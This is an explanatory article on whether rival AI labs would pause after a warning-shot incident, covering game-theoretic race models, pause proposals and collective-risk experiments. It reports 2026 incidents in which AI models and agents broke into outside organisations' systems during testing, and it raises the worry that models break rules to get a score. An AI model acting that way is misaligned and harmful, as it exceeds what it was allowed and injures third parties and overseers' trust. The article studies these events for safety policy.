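# Would rival AI labs pause after a warning shot, and how would a government moratorium differ?

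## What counts as a warning shot, a pause and a moratorium?

A pause in AI development is a period in which one or more companies stop some of their work on more capable AI systems, usually so that safety and security work can catch up. Campaigners first asked for one on a large scale in March 2023. In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of outside companies during testing. In the second half of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, each halted parts of their own work, but neither halt required other companies to stop. When one company pauses, a competitor can stop too, carry on or speed up. A government can try to remove that choice by ordering everyone to stop.

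The companies that matter most are the frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The Western ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is one competitor's estimate of the lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.

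### Where the work can stop

A model passes through roughly four stages, and a lab can stop at any of them. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming part of building a language model. The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for completing them. The third is internal use by the lab's own staff, and the fourth is public release. The stages overlap, since staff use early versions of a model while its training continues.

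A lab may be using its newest model internally, unseen by customers, for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable. If AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. A lab that cancels a release but keeps using the model in-house may lose revenue without slowing its research much. Anthropic has adopted a small restriction on this internal use. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before applying it to research on the capabilities of future models.

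OpenAI's written safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, also distinguishes between deployment and development. If a model's dangerous capabilities reach the "High" threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 7 August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical" in cyber capabilities, and that it had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The pause applied to work inside the company and did not require it to withdraw products from sale.

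Anthropic's decision of November 2026 shows how a lab can pause one stage of development while other work continues. Amodei announced that the company, which had planned to start pretraining its next model in November, would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time to make the model's weights (its learned numbers) more secure and to work on its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values). StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the paragraph on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Smaller-scale research continued inside the company, and UA.News reported that Amodei acknowledged in his notes that Anthropic would make up some of the lost time.

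Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had also released updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Press coverage of a single essay therefore describes at least three halts, affecting training, internal deployment and general release, but does not always distinguish them. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions the release pause in the headline and the training delay in the text.

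The stage also determines what a rival can check. Outsiders can see that a company has not released a model, but hardly any can see whether it has stopped pretraining or had a run planned for those weeks. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and computing power on later training stages anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose such a public sham. Neither offered evidence, and the doubt matters to a competitor deciding whether to match the delay.

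### What makes an incident a warning shot

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that many people read as evidence that AI could cause one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, uses the term more narrowly to mean "a limited, sub-existential disaster", something like a Chernobyl for AI. The break-ins of 2026 would hardly qualify under that definition but might under the first. *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writers sometimes use both "warning shot" and "fire alarm" for any warning sign.

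Under the broader definition, nobody can identify a warning shot from the event alone, because it depends on who is looking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, notes that evidence some people find convincing can have no effect on others, and lists as an open question which warning shots would matter to which decision makers. Here the decision makers are the executives and boards of a handful of companies, who understand the technology better than the public does and have far more to lose by stopping. They may see an event that alarms newspaper readers as a bug with a known fix. A technical result that means nothing to the public can also frighten the people who know how to interpret it.

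Four features of an incident could plausibly matter to a rival.

Severity is the obvious one. The range runs from a near miss in which nobody suffers any harm to an accident with many deaths.

The public attention an incident gets depends on more than its severity. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack drew little attention outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, reached only the billing systems and damaged nothing physical, yet the company shut the pipeline, motorists queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Companies also have some control over what the public learns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three break-ins by Google's Gemini during a test in May 2026 among the year's incidents. Google disclosed them on 18 September,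 after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, so for about four months competitors had no public event to respond to.

The cause of an incident may also be hard to establish. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website and said that it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. Such uncertainty gives a rival lab an easy reason to wait before pausing. The cause could be much harder to establish for some of the most severe incidents, such as a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that an AI model had helped somebody design a pathogen would be harder than tracing an ordinary outbreak.

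The last feature, whether a competitor's own models share the fault, probably bears most directly on that competitor's decision. If lab A's accident came from a mistake that only lab A made, lab B learns little about its own safety and gains an opening in the market. If the accident came from training methods that every lab uses, lab B has reason to worry about its own models whatever lab A does next. Between July and September 2026, according to KTVU's list, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations. This suggests that the labs had some problem in common, though exactly what is less clear. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let its model reach the internet during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm. A lab that accepts this kind of explanation can repair its test environment and keep training, but that repair would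 not solve the problem for a lab that thinks its models are too willing to break rules in pursuit of a score.

### Three kinds of halt

A unilateral pause is a halt that one lab imposes on itself, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's pretraining delay was unilateral because Amodei did not make it depend on what anyone else did.

A coordinated pause is a halt that several labs agree on, or that each enters on the understanding that the others will too. In early December 2026 this was still a proposal. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to pass a common ceiling on capability until they can better monitor how their models behave. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that his essay announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force. The labs would first have to agree on how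 to measure progress. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text (lower is better). But each lab tests on different data, and training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured during pretraining, so Pachocki wants to combine several measures. A halt confined to pretraining would have a similar problem, because reinforcement learning can keep improving the models a lab already has.

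A moratorium is a halt that a government orders and can enforce, or that governments agree between themselves. People often use the word for voluntary halts too, which obscures the most important difference here. A lab can end its own pause whenever it likes, but it can't lift a moratorium and faces a penalty for defying one.

Every halt leaves some outsiders, developers whom it does not bind. These are all other developers in a unilateral pause, and those beyond the reach of the country's law in a national moratorium. Every halt also needs an exit condition, which can be a date, a test or somebody's decision. Anthropic combined a date with a decision, aiming to resume in January but to wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its own progress on safety. Pachocki's ceiling would lift after a test.

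Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it, and it is the term Amodei prefers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and also announces the delay. These positions are compatible because the delay completely stopped pretraining of one model but only slowed Anthropic as a whole. If the company made up none of the time, a six-week delay would, by Amodei's own figures, use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival and less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

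### The question in conditional form

"Would the labs pause?" is too loose to answer. A usable version starts from an incident at one lab, A, and asks about another, B: how likely is B to stop, at which stage, and for how long? In symbols, the quantity of interest is

$$P(\text{B halts stage } s \text{ for at least time } t \mid \text{incident at A})$$

and it takes a different value for each choice of $s$ and $t$. The chance that B holds back a release for two weeks could be high while the chance that it halts pretraining for six months is close to zero. The answer also depends on the incident's features, and on whether A itself stops, because B may be responding to A's accident or to A's absence from the race.

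Labs also delay models for ordinary reasons, so a pause by B after an incident at A does not show that the incident caused it. The figure needs a comparison with how often B would have paused without the incident. Causes are hard to identify in the 2026 cases. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's slowdown: the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and separate evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI was therefore lab A, responding to both its own accident and a test result. About four months after the attack, Anthropic, the natural lab B, delayed its pretraining, but Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He may have meant only incidents at Anthropic, but on his account the clearest halt to pretraining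 that year was not a response to a warning shot.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known attempt to bring about a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It cited no accident and based its argument on what AI might soon do and on an "out-of-control race" between labs.

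The signatories wanted the labs to pause voluntarily. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", which makes it a coordinated pause and required more proof than any lab's announcement in 2026 supplied. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". During the six months, the labs would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit the results. The request covered only one stage of AI development. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not seeking to halt all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

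The signatories did not say how a lab would know before training that a system would be more powerful than GPT-4, how long "quickly" was, or which government should act. The precedents they listed were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. None of these involved a few companies competing for a market of this size.

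A week after the letter's date, Fortune (2023) reported that its signatories included Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. No coordinated pause followed. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not present this as compliance and offered no way to check it. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard benchmarks. At least one leading lab was therefore training the kind of model the letter had asked labs not to train during those six months. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI the same month. No government imposed the moratorium that the letter had called for if the labs failed to act.

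This is weak evidence about warning shots, since there had not been one. It is better evidence about what a public appeal achieves without an accident, a lab that has agreed to go first or a law to back it. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with some 134,000 signatures, drops the six-month limit and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it.

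## Why would a lab stop, or carry on, when a rival stops?

When one lab stops after an accident, a competitor that carries on can take the lead, but it also keeps running whatever risk alarmed the lab that stopped. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps to show which facts would affect the competitor's decision.

### A game between two labs

Suppose that labs A and B are level, and that each must either continue its capabilities research or pause it. If only one of them pauses, the lab that continues gains a lead worth $v$ and the lab that pauses loses the same amount. A disaster would cost each lab $L$, whoever caused it. Its probability is $p$ if both labs continue, $q$ if only one does, and zero if both pause. These are A's payoffs, and B's mirror them:

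| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | $0$ | $-v - qL$ |
| **A continues** | $v - qL$ | $-pL$ |

If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and $v - qL$ by continuing, so it prefers to pause when

$$qL > v.$$

A joint pause is then stable, because neither lab gains by breaking it. If B continues, A gets $-v - qL$ by pausing and $-pL$ by continuing, so it prefers to pause when

$$(p - q)L > v.$$

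Here $p - q$ is the risk that A removes by stopping alone. A lab for which both inequalities hold will pause whatever its rival does. If two active labs are at most twice as dangerous as one ($p \le 2q$), any lab that satisfies $(p - q)L > v$ also satisfies $qL > v$.

An example shows what a warning shot could do. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose the lead is worth $v = 10$ and the loss from a disaster is $L = 1000$. Before the warning, the labs put the risk of disaster at 1% if both continue and 0.8% if only one does. After it, they put the risk at 4% and 3.5%, respectively.

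| Outcome for A | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A continues, B pauses | 2 | −25 |
| Both continue | −10 | −40 |
| A pauses, B continues | −18 | −45 |

Before the warning, each lab does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Continuing gets it 2 rather than 0 if its rival pauses, and −10 rather than −18 if its rival continues. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both labs continue and get −10, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused. A promise to pause doesn't help here, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

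After the warning, a lab that carried on alone would gain a lead worth 10 but face an expected loss of 35, so a lab that expects its rival to stop will stop too. A lab that expects its rival to continue will also continue, because stopping alone would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point, which is worth 5. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both labs stopping or both continuing, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

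How sure does A have to be? If A thinks that B will pause with probability $x$, it should pause when

$$x\,qL + (1 - x)(p - q)L > v.$$

With the numbers after the warning, this gives $x > 1/6$, so A needs little assurance. If the lead were worth 30 instead of 10, A would need to be more than five-sixths sure. The same accident and the same estimates of danger could therefore lead to a quick joint halt in one market and no halt in another.

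*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the usual case for racing to human-level AI treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This objection is strong in an assurance game, where a lab has a reason to continue only if it expects its rival to continue.

The result is sensitive to $p - q$. The example assumes that one lab working alone is nearly as dangerous as two, which could be true if either would soon reach the same dangerous capability. If each lab instead ran its own separate 3.5% risk, the combined risk would be about 6.9%. Stopping alone would then save about 34, and each lab would pause whatever the other did. If $p = q$, a lab that expects its rival to continue gains no safety by stopping, however large $L$ is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result for a different reason. In its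 model, players race regardless of the size of the catastrophe because the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. In the two-lab game, though, a joint pause remains stable as long as $qL > v$.

$L$ also has to be the lab's own loss, which may be much smaller than society's. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes if they can lose no more than they are able to pay. If the labs in the example would bear only a fifth of the loss of 1,000, $qL$ after the warning would be 7, less than the value of the lead, and the labs would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

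### Moving first

Real labs can decide one after the other. Suppose A stops first after the warning and B can see it. B gets 0 if it also stops and −25 if it carries on, so it stops. A can work this out in advance, and it prefers 0 to the −40 it would get if both kept racing. In the assurance game, a visible first move therefore leads both labs to stop. It would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where B would carry on to get 2.

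The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, prove a version of this for two firms that develop a technology continuously until each stops for good. Further development raises a firm's profits, but it also adds to the risk of a disaster that would end all profits for both. Let $\pi$ be a firm's profit, $t$ the level that both firms have reached, and $\lambda(t)$ the rate at which disaster arrives at that level. If its rival stops at $t$, a firm wants to stop as well once

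$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial t_i}(t, t) \le \lambda(t),$$

where $t_i$ is the firm's own technology. The left side is the proportional gain in profit from going slightly further. A firm that could raise its profits by 2% with another month's work, at a 3% risk of ending the industry, would rather stop. If both firms see every stop at once, and each knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond this point in any equilibrium.

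The result depends heavily on those two conditions. When news of a stop travels slowly enough, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If one firm stops first, its rival doesn't know and keeps advancing, which adds to the risk. Each firm is also tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If the firms also suspect each other of being reckless types who never stop, and trust is low enough, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. Slow news is a concern for a halt to pretraining because competitors can hardly observe one from outside.

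Executives have described similar preferences. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh interpret these remarks to mean that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did.

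The remarks fit an assurance game, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both games prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ in whether an executive would still stop once his rivals had stopped and could not retaliate. Hassabis's answer comes fairly close to addressing that question, although advocating a pause is much easier than making one.

### More labs, unequal labs and a rival that blames the other lab

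The more labs there are, the more confident each must be that any given rival will stop. Suppose there are five labs and a single holdout is enough to spoil the pause. If a lab needs a one-in-six chance that all four others will stop, it must think each of them about 64% likely to do so, assuming their decisions are independent. If it needs a five-in-six chance, that figure rises to about 96%. The problem eases when labs can see each other's moves. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see it and follow, down to the last one, which also prefers to stop. But this can fail if even one lab moves in secret or has unusual payoffs.

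What a lab loses by pausing depends on whether it is ahead or behind. A leader that stops may lose first place to a laggard that carries on. If overtaking A is worth 40 to B in the example after the warning, B will continue even when A has stopped, because 40 exceeds the expected loss of 35. A will foresee this and continue too.

A follower that carries on when the leader pauses may still be cooperating. In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$. Risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that threshold, so the firm behind can catch up without adding to the risk. In the cooperative equilibrium, the follower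 develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may pause to let it do so. The two then advance together, no faster than the threshold rises.

Whether they cooperate depends on the hazard. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and $\lambda$ a summary measure of the danger of racing. Then:

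- if $\lambda < (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not;
- if $\lambda$ lies between $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$ and $(1 - g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- if $\lambda > (1 - g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A warning shot that raised the firms' estimate of $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.9 would make restraint possible but not certain. In one example with $\lambda = 0.9$, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that is enough to make it race. If safety is very far behind, the leader keeps racing even in the cooperative equilibrium, because it would lose more than it would gain by waiting for safety to catch up.

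Progress hidden inside a company makes restraint harder here too, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between developing a model and deploying it is short enough.

Both models assume that the firms agree about the danger. Suppose instead that the accident happened at A and B blames A's carelessness. B still thinks the risk is 3.5% if A works alone, but only 0.5% if B works alone, and 4% if both work. Whether or not A stops, B's research then adds half a percentage point of risk, worth 5, in exchange for a lead worth 10, so B carries on. If A still believes that either lab is equally dangerous, it would like a joint pause, but it knows B won't join one. Stopping alone saves A only 5, so it carries on too.

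One lab that is confident in its own competence is therefore enough to prevent a joint pause, and B has a financial interest in believing that A was careless. That belief is harder to defend when several labs disclose similar failures within months of each other, as they did in 2026.

### The race to the precipice

Most of these ideas go back to a short Oxford paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

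A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival succeeds, where $e$ is enmity between teams. A team with $e = 0$ does not care who wins, while one with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when $\mu$ is large, and cutting corners mostly decides it when $\mu$ is small.

Consider first a race in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. The cost is an extra $\varepsilon$ of disaster risk in the one case in $n$ where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

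$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the best team wins and chooses its safety according to its margin over the runner-up, $\Delta$:

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. At that level the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. With $\mu = 1$, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows capabilities | Everybody knows |
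|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous in both cases, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances. The most relevant result for pauses is $s = \Delta/e$, where $s$ is the leader's level of precaution, $\Delta$ is its margin over the runner-up, and $e$ is the level of enmity. A pause is a precaution that takes time. In this model the leader takes precautions in proportion to its margin, so it takes almost none if the runner-up is right behind.

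Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes things worse, while Fudenberg and Koh find that openness makes stopping easier. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn about rivals only to judge how much safety they can cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival slows down or speeds up.

The race model's simplicity also limits what it can show about warning shots. It has no accidents before the finish, so no event can change a team's view of the danger. It also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this amounts to assuming the disaster hurts all of them equally. A lab that expects its rival to take most of the blame would have less reason for caution.

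### The conditions for cooperation

Whether companies can escape such a race is the subject of the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation. To cooperate, in their sense, is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which asks less of a company than a full pause does. A company does so if it expects to gain more from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks others are to cooperate. They draw five factors from this comparison:

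- *High Trust*: each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- *Shared Upside*: mutual cooperation is worth a lot.
- *Low Exposure*: a company that cooperates alone loses little.
- *Low Advantage*: a company that exploits another's cooperation gains little.
- *Shared Downside*: mutual defection is very costly.

In the two-lab example, a warning shot affects the listed factors differently. It makes mutual racing worse (from −10 to −40) and exploiting a rival's pause less attractive (from 2 to −25), and both changes favour a pause. But it also makes pausing alone worse (from −18 to −45), since the lab that stops still faces the danger from the one that doesn't. Nor does it by itself create the trust that an assurance game requires.

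Askell and colleagues consider a stag hunt easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change to the payoffs or to the players' trust that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. Repetition also helps. Companies that meet again can reward cooperation and punish betrayal, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. They therefore think one-shot games like the one above make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak. They add that AI may be an exception. If progress is fast enough, the race is more like a single round, and the threat of later retaliation deters betrayal much less.

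They also list weaknesses in their analysis: real cooperation comes in degrees, companies can neglect safety without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. A pause adds another difficulty, because each lab has to decide what counts as matching the other's step. If lab A halts pretraining and lab B postpones a release, B may think it has cooperated while A thinks it has been exploited.

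### Would a warning shot change minds?

All these models treat a warning as an increase in the level of danger, to which the players respond. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, doubted that institutions respond this way. His essay *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) uses COVID-19 as a test. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to try to get governments to act sensibly on biological risk, as practice for AI. He reasoned that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions, it would not manage the much harder case of AI.

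He thought the biological case should have been easy, because governments fund many of the laboratories and few people have a strong interest in the research. AI, by contrast, has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by 2022 he judged that the biological effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He wrote that anyone who expects governments to take the danger seriously after an AI accident should explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

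Some commenters replied that he had picked one failure out of a mixed record. Governments acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and against the Y2K computer bug before it had done any harm. The United States also paid to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. On this view, the response depends on details such as whether the harm is sudden, whether it affects decision-makers personally and whether a workable plan is already available. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made the related point that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier, so COVID is only one example. This left a modest hope, perhaps a 10% chance, that governments would behave sensibly about AI.

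A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than anything governments have handled well, so even a response as good as the one to Y2K would fall short. On this view, the dispute is largely about how much governments have to get right. A government that could not run a wise long-term policy might still be able to order a six-month halt.

COVID is also a weaker test than it first appears, because its origin is still disputed and many officials never saw it as a warning about gain-of-function research. An AI accident with a clear cause would be a different kind of evidence. Soares's verdict is also slightly out of date, since President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. That order came five years after the pandemic began, and a response that slow would be far too late in an AI race where leads last for months.

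A commenter suggested in reply that a warning shot might lead the top labs to slow down without any change in policy. Soares was writing about governments, and his defender said that he placed more hope in the best companies than in the best governments. Soares's essay is therefore poor evidence that labs would ignore a warning. But it does suggest that a lab would be unwise to stop because it expects a government to soon make its rivals stop too.

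A warning can also frighten people and still lead labs to speed up. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as proof that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts, since the budget of America's National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. But America responded to Sputnik by speeding up. An AI system that broke through the defences of a major bank would frighten people and also show how valuable such a system could be to whoever controlled it. In the two-lab game, both the danger and $v$, the value of the lead, would rise. If $v$ went from 10 to 40 while the risks rose to 4% and 3.5%, carrying on would again be best whatever the rival did, and the labs would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

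How people respond to a warning seems to depend heavily on what they already believe. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes one person who reacted immediately to ChatGPT because years of thinking about AI had already settled what such a system would mean. It also argues that earlier warnings failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening. In 2022 a commenter on Soares's essay had a prediction market on whether a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, and it stood at 7%. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing, which Fudenberg and Koh cite in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Concern among the people who build the models is now wider than the 7% might suggest, though the signatures do not show that an incident caused it.

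*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that ambiguous warnings are the most worth planning for, and that almost nobody is planning for them. In the two-lab game, a plan is valuable because it changes the labs' expectations. If a lab has said in advance which events would make it stop, and its rivals believe it, they can raise their estimate of $x$ before anyone has established what went wrong.

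## What do experiments, war games and forecasts suggest?

Game theory can show that a joint pause would be stable once it existed, but not whether people would reach one. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on frontier labs, but researchers have paid volunteers to play games with a similar structure, and officials and analysts have acted out AI crises in tabletop exercises. A few forecasts have estimated the chance of a pause.

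### Paying to avert a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published an experiment called the collective-risk dilemma, which other researchers have often adapted. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment, describes its rules. Six people each started with €40. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost those savings too with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

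A player who gave €2 in every round would contribute a fair share of €20 and keep the other €20 for certain if the rest of the group did the same. If nobody gave anything, each player would keep on average €36 at the 10% risk, €20 at the 50% risk and only €4 at the 90% risk.

Even so, only about half of the groups facing the 90% risk reached the target, and most groups in the experiment as a whole failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, players contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target. A near miss is the worst way to fail, because members give up almost enough money to protect their savings and may still lose them.

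A warning shot would move the labs from something like the 10% game towards the 90% game. On this evidence, they would probably try harder to avoid disaster but could easily do too little. For example, four labs might stop while a fifth carried on, or all five might stop for one month when the safety work needed three months.

The volunteers also had an easier problem than the labs in two respects. They learned after each round what every other player had contributed, whereas a lab can hardly see whether a rival has stopped pretraining. And volunteers who contributed did not fall behind those who didn't, but a lab that pauses alone loses its place in the race on top of bearing the cost of the delay. The success rate among labs could therefore be lower than one half. On the other hand, executives deciding the future of their companies would presumably think harder than people playing for €40.

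Talking seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar experiment in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Players inclined to cooperate became more willing to keep contributing after their group fell behind, but messages had no effect on committed free riders. If labs behave the same way, public statements by executives could keep willing companies in a pause but would not bring in a company that had decided to exploit it.

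Unequal resources could cause another difficulty. When researchers repeated Milinski's experiment with players who had different starting sums, from €20 to €60, they found that the players divided the effort unjustly. Frontier labs are far more unequal in money, computing power and position in the race, so they could agree that a pause was necessary and still argue about who should give up most.

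### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew that €120 would be enough. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared a known danger threshold with an uncertain one. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarises the experiments on this question, groups that know the threshold can coordinate to stay on the safe side of it. When the threshold is uncertain, cooperation collapses and catastrophe is "all but guaranteed".

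A calculation shows why. Suppose that five labs can prevent a disaster by pausing for a combined total of $T$ lab-months, so that two labs pausing for three months each would contribute six. A month's pause costs a lab $c = 1$, and a disaster would cost each lab $L = 10$. If everybody knows that $T = 20$, each lab can pause for four months. A lab that stopped a month early would save 1 and lose 10, so no lab has a reason to do it. (If nobody else pauses, one lab can't prevent the disaster at an acceptable cost, so a joint failure is stable too.)

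Now suppose that $T$ could be anywhere between $a$ and $b$, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more month of pausing lowers the chance of disaster by $1/(b-a)$. A lab gains from pausing for another month only if

$$\frac{L}{b-a} > c,$$

while all $n$ labs together gain if

$$\frac{nL}{b-a} > c.$$

If the range runs from 10 to 30, an extra month of pausing is worth 0.5 to the lab that pauses and 2.5 to the five labs combined, but the pausing lab gives up 1. The labs would all be better off if each paused for six months, which would cover the whole range, but each would rather leave the extra months to the others, so the joint pause breaks down. If the range were only 18 to 22, an extra month would be worth 2.5 to the lab itself, more than the 1 it gives up, and a joint pause of 4.4 months each would be stable again.

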